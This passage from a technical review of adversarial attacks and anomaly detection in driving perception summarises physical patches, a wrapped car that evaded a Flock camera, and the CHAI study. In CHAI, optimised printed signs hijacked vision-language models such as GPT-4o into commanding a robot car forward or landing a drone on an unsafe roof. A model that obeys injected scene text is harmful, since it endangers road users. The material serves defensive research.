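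The networks attacked in all four studies are old, and developers have since replaced them with larger ones trained on more data. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a detector on sale today would perform. The search method still applies, because it needs only a model whose loss the attacker can calculate or estimate, so a team can run it against its own current network. A whole vehicle also uses tracking over time, maps and other sensors, so tests on commercial cars have to be judged separately from tests on a single network.

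### Signs that a model treats as instructions

A newer attack uses written words against vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Some experimental robots, drones and driving systems rely on these models, and developers hope the models' general knowledge will help in unusual situations for which they have little training data. But a vision-language model can also read text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024), Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues drew instructions onto images and switched GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model of this type, to a different task in 15.8% of attempts. They found that the attack works only on models that read characters and follow instructions well, two abilities that developers try to improve.

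Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, systematically searched for effective signs. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its data but can put a sign in view. The attacker can also send test images to the model beforehand and knows the operator's standing instructions to the model. As in the earlier attacks, the search looks for one design that works across many images, but it chooses words as well as colours. One language model proposes short commands, the target model's answers show which ones work, and a trial-and-error search then picks wording and colours together.

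The group tested three tasks with images. In the first, the model answers a series of questions about the views from six cameras, and a driving system called DriveLM then chooses an action. In the second, a drone making an emergency landing has to choose the empty roof out of two. In the third, CloudTrack searches from the air for a vehicle that matches a description, and the attacker tries to make it mistake a civilian car for a police car. Only a fourth experiment was physical. The group printed the signs, placed one small robot car in front of another, and checked whether the model made the car behind proceed when it should have stopped.

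The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with the sign. The images for the first three tasks were not part of the search.

| Task | What was real | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decision | Street photographs, with the sign pasted in | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone landing | Nothing; simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
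| Aerial tracking | Nothing; simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Car, camera and printed sign | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | Car, camera and printed sign | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

On the images used in the search, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of driving cases and 72.8% of landing cases. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives a best rate of 95.5%, but its detailed results give 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect came from the sign. Burbano's group attributed the difference on new images to GPT-4o's better reading, which agrees with what Kimura's group found.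 Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less susceptible.

The group also let the model steer a simulated drone through a whole landing, so that each decision changed the next camera image. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

In the robot-car experiment, the camera and object recognition worked properly. GPT-4o's written answer described the obstacle and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. An alarm for missed objects would not have fired, since the model had missed none. This error fits neither the hiding nor the appearing type, so a threat model for a system that can read should list it separately.

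Two further experiments show how much the search contributes. For the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded about 6% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours about 26%, and signs from the full search 73%. The group also optimised a separate sign for each image. These signs worked 84% of the time on the images they were made for but only 48% on new ones. The sign optimised across many images stayed above 70% on both, which is the benefit that averaging over scenes is meant to bring.

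An ordinary patch, optimised with full access to the weights of another model, LLaVA-1.6, did worse than the signs on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%, which is far too large to be practical. The comparison is only rough because the models differ.

Making the model ignore all text would stop the attack but also remove a useful ability. Burbano's group give the example of a road worker holding up a sign with a safety message. A driving system has to obey that sign and disregard a similar one from a prankster, so it has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. People cannot reliably spot the attack by reading the signs either, because signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also changed the driving decision.

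### A wrapped car and a Flock camera

Most physical attacks have been tested on research models, but one recent test targeted a commercial product. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates and record a vehicle's make, colour and visible damage. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past one of these cameras at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He said the camera recorded the Toyota but did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026).

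A few weeks later, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a fuller account, in which the results were less impressive. It describes tests that Swearingen's project, noRecognition, carried out with the motoring channel Donut Media. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only at 75% or above, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car after its bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view, and the car was still easy for a person to see.

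The digital testing behind the wrap was much more extensive, with Fast Company reporting 31.7 million tests against 11 vision models. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, these tests simulated the printing and filming and used full access to the models' weights. One model came from a camera that had been used in the field, and it missed the best pattern in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The rate was 90% on YOLOv5, a widely available research detector. Because a private project could extract a working detector from a camera, a manufacturer should not rely on keeping its weights secret.

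No single pattern has fooled all 11 models, and nobody has published an independent audit or the Flock camera's logs, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns private because camera operators could use them to retrain their models. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier sees no reason to trust similar patterns sold on clothing without serious testing. The Yaris is better evidence than an untested shirt. It shows that a hiding attack on a commercial detector is possible with extreme measures, but it is one car with one type of camera, so it gives no basis for a success rate.

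### What weakens a physical attack

The gap between the digital and physical results for the Yaris is typical. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh measured this kind of gap under controlled conditions at Graz University of Technology. They arranged six items indoors, including a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, and printed a patch designed to make YOLOv3 miss everything in view. They then changed one condition at a time and repeated each change digitally.

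The patch stopped hiding the tennis racket once the two were about 400 pixels apart in the image. Enlarging the patch from 12% to 30% of the image width made it considerably stronger. It still worked when the researchers turned it up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but it failed when they rotated it more than about 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Distance, size and angle had broadly similar effects on the digital version of the patch, though that version was stronger.

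The printed and digital patches differed most under changes in lighting. Dimming the room made little difference, but the printed patch lost its effect entirely when the picture became so bright that parts of it turned pure white. The digital patch kept working at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored a mean average precision of 40 with the printed patch in view, compared with 14 when the researchers imitated the same light on a computer, even though they had trained a small network to make the imitation as close as possible. Real light reflects and scatters from paper in ways that a simple change of colour values doesn't reproduce.

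This supports the decision of Eykholt's group to include real photographs in their search. It also means that engineers who test a model by pasting patches into recorded images will often overstate the danger from printed patches. The researchers acknowledge that the Graz experiment was limited to one static indoor scene, ordinary paper and two old detectors. An attacker could also measure the lighting at a particular junction and prepare for it.

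Some physical attacks fail at long range and others at close range. When Eykholt's group tried to make Inception-v3 classify a coffee mug as a cash machine, all four failures in 14 photographs came from 24 inches or more. With a set of graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign, all five failures in 15 photographs came from within ten feet, and the stickers worked every time from 15 to 40 feet. An attack that fails only at close range can still be dangerous, because a vehicle may not have room to stop. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if a patch hides a pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away. A success rate averaged over all distances can hide this danger, so tests should report results separately for the distances at which the car still has time to react.

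The most consistent weakness of these objects and markings is that they transfer poorly to an unknown model. Tu's group trained two copies of PIXOR that differed only in their random starting values. An object optimised on one copy hid cars from the other in 54% or 74% of cases, depending on which copy it was optimised on. When they moved an object from PIXOR to detectors of a different design, the rate was 20.1% for PointRCNN and 8.2% for PointPillar. The patches in the Graz study were also specific to the detectors they were made for. Changing the model can therefore make an existing pattern ineffective, at least for a while. For example, Assodigitale reports that the artist Adam Harvey, who designed make-up and hairstyles in 2010 to defeat face detection, now warns that those looks no longer work.

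An attacker who doesn't know the target model can partly make up for this by optimising one pattern on several other models. Brown's group optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, where it worked if it was large enough. A printed patch also had some effect on a commercial recognition app that they had not used in the optimisation, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Written signs may transfer more easily, because many models can read the same words. Burbano's group did not test this, since they optimised a separate sign for each model and measured transfer only to new images.

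## Why learned models fail on point anomalies

A pattern that fools one network often fails on another, but most networks share the design and training methods that make such patterns possible. These methods also explain why a network can mistake a mattress for road. Researchers disagree about which cause matters most, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) found no consensus even for deliberate attacks. Reasonable evidence supports five causes, which produce different errors, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

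### A closed list of labels

A network that must choose from a fixed list of classes has no correct answer for an object outside that list. In training, every example has a correct label, and the loss falls as the network gives that label more probability. No example trains the network to spread its probability evenly when no class fits. If the list has no class for mattresses, the network therefore labels a mattress as road, car or whichever other class scores highest.

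A detector can also miss an anomalous object entirely. It draws a box only where the score for some class is high enough, and it treats the rest of the image as background. Its training images contain many unlabelled objects, such as bins and cardboard boxes, and training penalises the detector for reporting them. It can therefore learn to ignore the kinds of object that later appear in the road.

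Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how confidently a network picks a label when none is right. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80% on the house numbers, compared with 95% on new photographs of the ten classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. These were whole images of unfamiliar content, so the figures don't apply to a pallet in an otherwise normal street. But the lower average confidence on house numbers shows that confidence carries some information about unfamiliarity, which anomaly scores are designed to use.

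Adding a label for mattresses fixes the problem only for mattresses. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car-parts manufacturer Bosch explain that there are a great many rare situations, each with a low probability. Collecting them by chance would take a practically impossible amount of driving.

### Confidence far from the training data

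The loss counts only the training images, so training does little to constrain the network's output on very different inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training images.

The proof concerns networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

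f(x) = Vx + a

Here V holds one row of weights for each label, and a holds one constant for each label. Now multiply the input x by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, and a straight line that has left one of these regions cannot return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the logits of two labels k and i is

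α(vₖ − vᵢ)·x + (aₖ − aᵢ),

where vₖ and vᵢ are the rows of V for the two labels. The first term grows with α while the second stays fixed. Unless the top two labels tie exactly, the winner's lead grows without limit and its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

For example, suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 2. The confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the constants are zero, tripling the input raises the difference to 6 and the confidence to 99.75%, although the tripled input contains no new evidence for the class. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number before softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't remove the problem, because a larger α cancels the division.

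Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has an important limit, because a photograph can't be scaled indefinitely. A pixel can't be brighter than white. They therefore tested the network trained on CIFAR-10 with random noise, and it reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied the noise by a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range of brightness, confidence still exceeded 95% for 99.9% of them. Valid but meaningless images can thus get near-certain labels, though the theorem can't be used to predict how often real objects do.

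In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness by changing images greatly while keeping the model's answer the same. They found that such inputs are spread widely through the space of possible inputs, well away from the dataset.

Hein's group also tried to reduce the overconfidence by adding noise images to the training set and penalising high confidence on and around them. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers, which look very different from the training images, and accuracy on the ten known classes did not fall. But confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which has photographs much like the training images but of other everyday things. A pallet on a road is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case, since it has the edges, shadows and textures of ordinary street objects.

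This cause should lead networks to mislabel some natural anomalies with high confidence, so a vehicle that slows down only when its network is unsure will not slow down for them. Willers and colleagues consider this problem serious because reliable confidence estimates would allow several established safety measures, such as relying more on another sensor or handing control to the driver.

### Small changes that add up

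Deliberate attacks also benefit from the number of values in an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change every value by at most ε, the best strategy is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. For n values with an average absolute weight of m, the score then shifts by

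ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every value by 0.01 can shift the score by about 15. A person would hardly notice the change, yet a logit gap of 6 is enough for 99.75% confidence.

A printed patch covers only part of the image, but it can change the values there by much more. If it changes 5% of the values (7,526 of them) by 0.5 each, the shift is 0.5 × 0.01 × 7,526, or about 38. This is more than twice the shift from the faint change over the whole image, so an attacker can succeed by changing only a small region.

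The effects add up only if the changes match the signs of the weights. If each value in the patch went up or down by 0.5 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.4 instead of 38. This fits what Tu's group found, that a randomly shaped object on a car's roof barely affected a lidar detector. It also suggests that this cause matters much less for lost cargo, because the colours of an object such as a mattress are not chosen to match a network's weights.

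Goodfellow's group supported the account with experiments using a one-step attack that treats the network as if it were linear. The attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.1, it made a network misclassify 87% of images, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong labels. The attack also worked without a deep network, raising a linear classifier's error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s to 99%, up from 1.6%. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Adding random noise during training left that rate at 86% to 90%, but training on attacked images lowered it to 17.9%.

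Real networks, however, are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its attacked version lie in the same linear region, as the explanation assumes. They did not, and the network was more non-linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation but not accumulation, since a network can pass through many regions while its output keeps moving in broadly the same direction. The figures of 15 and 38 illustrate why many inputs help an attacker, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how large a patch has to be for a particular detector.

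### Context from other parts of the image

A network's output for one object can depend on pixels far away from it. In a convolutional network, each value in a layer is computed from a small area of the previous layer, often three by three values. After ten such layers, each output depends on an area of 21 by 21 pixels. If the network also halves the image's width and height after the second, fourth, sixth and eighth layers, the area grows to about 140 by 140. Detectors with dozens of layers can draw on most of the image. Transformers, a newer design, can compare every part of an image with every other part within a single layer.

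Training encourages networks to use context because an object's surroundings help to identify it. A blurred shape 80 metres away is more likely to be a car if it is on a road than if it is in a tree. A network that ignored everything outside the shape would probably miss more small and distant objects.

A patch can affect objects it does not touch. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections of objects whose own pixels it left unchanged, so the detector must have been using pixels from elsewhere in the image. The effect has a limited range, since the patch in the Graz experiments stopped hiding an object once the two were far enough apart. An engineer investigating a missed pedestrian may therefore find nothing wrong with the pedestrian's own pixels when the cause is a poster on a wall behind.

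Context can cause natural failures too. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a familiar object in an unusual place acts like an unknown one if the model depends on location. A detector that has learned to expect bicycles at road level may fail on one mounted upright on a car's roof. The remedy is more varied training images. A detector of unfamiliar objects may not react, because the bicycle itself is ordinary.

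### Features that mean nothing to people

Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work largely by changing such patterns. They define a feature f as a function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

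E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, changed it very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole of CIFAR-10 and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs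 of cats.

In that version, the group picked each new label at random. In a second version, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The visible content was then systematically misleading, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

The result helps explain why some attacks transfer between models. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a pattern that changes these features can fool several networks. The features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some of them respond to small patterns that appear meaningless on their own but are closely tied to visible features of the same class.

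Human judgement is a poor guide to which test objects a network will fail on. A network may fail on a plain grey box because it associates the box's surface texture with road, yet handle a brightly coloured sculpture correctly. Willers and colleagues argue similarly that testers can hardly tell in advance which rare situations will be critical for a network, because people describe scenes in terms of objects and weather, while the network works on pixel values.

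### The dispute over where adversarial inputs lie

If attacks use real features of the data, a detector of unfamiliar inputs might miss them. The opposing view is that adversarial inputs lie outside the data. Camera images fill only a thin part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel grids. Goodfellow's group compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they appear to work on natural data but fail on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. On this view, one could catch an attack by measuring how far an input lies from the manifold.

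Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). In images of handwritten letters, some background pixels always have the same value, so an attack that changes them produces an image that cannot occur in the data. In the same study, the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers. Attacked photographs had more of their content in directions that clean photographs rarely use.

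The best evidence for the other side is the training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, since a network could not learn to recognise real cats from changes unrelated to real cats. Attacks that stay on the manifold also support this side. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested such an attack on artificial data from the surface of a sphere, where the manifold is known exactly. With natural images, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks along the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it, although the study could only approximate the manifold.

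*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) shows how both kinds of attack can exist for the same image. Attacks forced off the manifold needed only small changes, which looked like noise, while attacks kept on it needed larger changes that made sense to a person. One of these turned a plane into a bird partly by shortening the wings. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change will therefore tend to leave the manifold.

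Crawford and colleagues ran the most direct test of how often attacks use shared features. They attacked one network and checked whether the attacked image also changed the average output of four others, which differed only in their random starting values. If that output changed too, the attack had probably used features of the data. If it barely changed, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the first network's weights, which the group calls an adversarial bug.

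Weak attacks were mostly bugs, and stronger ones mostly used features. When the attack could alter each colour value by 1 step out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks moved the other networks by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. That share fell to 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8. Crawford's group think that the two types lie on a continuous spectrum. They tested only convolutional networks on small images.

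The two views can also both be true of the same image. An attacked photograph may combine the visible shape of a dog with fine patterns typical of cats. Each part occurs in real photographs, but the combination does not, so the image can use real features and still lie off the manifold. A detector that checks only whether each feature is familiar would miss this image, but it would have a better chance of catching it if it checked whether the shape and the fine patterns agree.

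Crawford's group randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images. This restored the correct label for 86% of images from an attack designed to affect only one network, but 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label. A defence that checks whether the answer changes under small transformations would therefore catch many bugs but few attacks that use shared features.

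A printed patch alters pixels by far more than 8 steps, so by extension it probably relies mostly on features. Crawford and colleagues did not test patches, but Tu's rooftop objects give some support for this. The objects kept most of their effect on a second copy of the PIXOR detector with different starting values, so they did not depend on one set of weights. They worked much less often on detectors of other designs, which suggests that many of the features were specific to PIXOR's design.

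Distance from the manifold therefore helps catch attackers who ignore it, but it is a weak defence on its own. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. An attacker who knows that a system measures distance can search for a change that also keeps the distance small. That change may have to be larger or more visible, but a printed patch already allows this.

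### Landing in a gap and searching for one

People often speak of both lost cargo and attacks as "exploiting a corner case", but the phrase covers two different processes. Schmidt's definition of a corner case depends on the training data alone. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, define it by the model's errors instead. An input x is a corner case if, for some small change δ,

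model(x + δ) ≠ correct label of x.

The term "point anomaly" here covers images that the model already misclassifies and images so close to the border between two labels that a small change would switch the model's label. An image of an ordinary stop sign can be a point anomaly if it lies near such a border, even if the training set contains many stop signs.

A natural anomaly exposes a model's weakness by chance. Ouyang's group cite a collision between a Tesla and a trailer, which they link to the trailer's white colour against a bright sky and its high ride height. These conditions happened to coincide in a way that the system handled badly.

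The share of inputs that cause errors largely determines the risk from natural objects, but the risk from an attack depends more on whether any such input exists and how hard it is to find. Suppose that one in a million printed patterns of a certain size would hide a pedestrian from a detector. A pattern on an ordinary shirt would almost never do so, and a fleet could drive for years without a failure. But an attacker with access to the model's gradient could use it to search for one of these rare patterns, and might find one within a few thousand steps.

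A low failure rate on real debris is therefore good evidence that a model handles debris, but very weak evidence that it resists attacks. Likewise, a detector trained to resist patches may still fail on a pallet, because its training data may never have included one. The closed label list and overconfidence affect both kinds of anomaly, but small changes that add up mostly help an attacker who can calculate which changes to make.

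### Larger models and vision-language models

Vision-language models, in principle, remove the closed label list. They can output "mattress" even if no developer added a mattress class. Their training data is also broader, so fewer objects are unfamiliar. Both advantages help with natural anomalies and directly address the first cause.

Making models larger does not remove the other causes. Hein's theorem holds for ReLU networks of any size. It does not apply to transformers, on which most vision-language models rely, but nobody has proved that transformers become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Transformers also make more use of context. *GeoDetect* shows that attacks still shift the internal representations of models that combine images and text, and Burbano's group used written signs to exploit models' ability to read. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*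 (2026) argues that adversarial examples arise because the set of images a network assigns to a concept has too many dimensions. If so, removing them would require shrinking that set, which greater capability alone might not do.

Changing the training method has a clearer effect on attacks. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, the smallest change that could manipulate its features became about four times as large, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. This training makes an attack harder but adds no information about pallets.

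Vision-language models can also leave out a hazard that they are able to report, because the question did not ask for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this with the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Shin gave models the same input twice, once with an open instruction to report everything important and once with a narrow task. The measure counts only hazards that the model reported under the open instruction, so an omission under the narrow one cannot be due to a lack of ability.

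Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. Given an open-ended instruction, four models reported nearly all of the life-threatening findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported 8% of them and the smaller GPT-4o mini 9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 48% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 53%. The larger model in each pair did no better than the smaller one.

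More advanced models varied widely. In 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 reported none of the extra findings under a narrow task, though only nine of its answers to the nodule work-up were usable for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96%, and still reported 96% when Shin forbade it to mention anything else. A capable model can therefore avoid this omission, and Shin suggests the outcome depends on how developers balance following instructions against reporting dangers. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, and later models may behave differently.

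A test with images gave similar results. Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything visible. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of cases when describing the image and in none when counting ribs.

The effect was weaker in driving. In 36 written traffic scenarios, Shin asked the models to report the status of the vehicle ahead while another hazard was present, such as a child entering the road. They mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with almost 100% under an open instruction. When told to report the vehicle ahead and nothing else, they mentioned it in 8% to 33% of cases. These lower rates partly reflect obedience, since the instruction forbade mentioning the hazard. Shin thinks the models omitted driving hazards less often than medical findings because the hazards were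 more striking. By that reasoning, models would omit a chain across an entrance more often than a child, but the study did not test this.

These driving scenarios were text, so the results show only what a model reports once it has the information. A real system could also fail earlier, by missing something in the camera image. The results still matter for monitor design, because a developer who replaces a list of 19 labels with a vision-language model, but asks it only about the car ahead, is still restricting what the system can report.

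Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model received the original description and the first model's narrow report, and had to flag any critical finding the report left out. It caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alarms on 24 similar descriptions without a second hazard. The check requires another model run, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for each second the check takes.

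## Detecting unfamiliar objects in camera images

To detect an object it has no label for, such as a mattress on the road, a driving system usually computes an anomaly score for each pixel. The score should be higher for the mattress than for the road around it, and the software flags every pixel that scores above a threshold chosen by an engineer. Methods differ in how they compute the score and what they require. Some need only the existing network, while others need a second model, which can have billions of weights. Researchers rank the methods by a few standard measures, which can make a detector look much better than it would be in a car.

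### How researchers score a detector

At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image has five pixels that, sorted from highest to lowest score, are anomaly, normal, anomaly, normal, normal. Precision is 1 at the first anomalous pixel and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is their mean, 0.83, which most papers would write as 83. A detector that ranks pixels at random gets an AP about equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is close to zero for small obstacles.

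FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. Even a low FPR95 can mean many errors. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports a comparison in which the lowest FPR95 on one set of real road images is 2.52%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 53,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in a 2048 by 1024 image. If obstacles cover 0.12% of the image, as in the Lost and Found test set, it would correctly flag about 2,400 pixels, so only about 4% of all flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle. FPR95 also doesn't show where the errors are. They could form thin outlines around parked cars, which software can filter out, or a phantom obstacle in the lane.

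Pixel measures favour large objects as well. If an image contains a cow of 100,000 pixels and a brick of 500, a detector that finds only the cow has caught 99.5% of the anomalous pixels but half of the objects. Object-level measures therefore join neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and compare these with the real objects. For a real object k and the flagged regions P that touch it, the adjusted overlap is

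sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where A is the part of P that lies on other real objects. Leaving out A avoids penalising a detector for merging two boxes that stand side by side. The positive predictive value (PPV) of a flagged region is the share of its pixels that lie on a real object. A summary score, F1*, counts an object as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold, counts a region as a false alarm if its PPV does not, and averages the result over several thresholds. VL-Anomaly, the detector that He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, developed, has an AP of 95.1 on a benchmark of large anomalies but an F1* of only 48.7.

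Some scores also leave out most of the image. The standard Lost and Found score counts only pixels on the road and pavement. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called PixOOD with and without this restriction. With it, PixOOD had an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8%. When every pixel counted, the AP fell to 0.2, barely better than random ranking, and the FPR95 rose to 70%, because the detector raised so many false alarms away from the road. A car could ignore alarms outside its path, so the drop overstates the practical problem. But the car would first have to identify the road, which the benchmark's labels already mark, and a mistake could make it ignore a real obstacle.

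### The camera benchmarks

*Fishyscapes* (2019) has two parts. Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them, and Lost and Found adds labels to real images of road hazards from the older dataset of the same name. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, also has two parts, one with large anomalies anywhere in the scene and one with small obstacles on the road. RoadAnomaly is a set of internet photographs of animals, rocks and debris.

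| Benchmark | Public validation images | Test images with private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 | 1,000 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 | 275 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 10 | 100 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 30 | 327 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | none |

Many papers report results on the public images because anyone can compute a score on them. These sets are too small to reliably rank detectors with similar scores. A detector that found the obstacle in all 30 images of a set could still miss almost one in ten on the road, by the usual 95% statistical bound, even if the images are independent of each other.

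### Scores from an existing network

The scores that take the least compute need no training, because they use the logits that the segmentation network already computes. The table shows four of them for a network with three labels. The known pixel lies in the middle of a car, the unknown pixel on a pallet, and the border pixel where a car meets the road. Higher scores mean less familiar content.

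| Score | Formula | Known (8, 1, 0) | Unknown (4, −2, −3) | Border (5, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 − max p | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Maximum logit | −max z | −8 | −4 | −5 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z) | −8.0 | −4.0 | −5.7 |

The network's softmax confidence is above 99.6% for both the known pixel and the unknown pixel on the pallet. The pallet pixel has a slightly higher anomaly score than the known one, but the border pixel's score is much higher than both, so any threshold low enough to catch the pallet would also flag the outline of every car. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across classes, has the same fault. The maximum logit and the energy keep the information that softmax discards, and by both measures the pallet pixel is the least familiar of the three.

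Logits also vary between classes. If road pixels typically have a maximum logit of 12 and bicycle pixels one of 6, a maximum logit of 6 is unusually low for road but normal for a bicycle. Standardised max logits (SML) correct for this by subtracting the predicted class's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They also smooth the scores near borders. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, Yan and Elger list an AP of 6.0 for softmax confidence, 18.8 for the maximum logit and 36.6 for SML. Even so, an unfamiliar object such as a pallet may not get a low logit. Hein and colleagues proved that logits can keep growing as an input becomes less like the training data.

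Another option is to look at features, the list of numbers that the network computes for each location before it produces logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these numbers, h, lie from the average μ of the nearest class c, taking into account how much the features normally vary (their covariance Σ):

M(h) = min over c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

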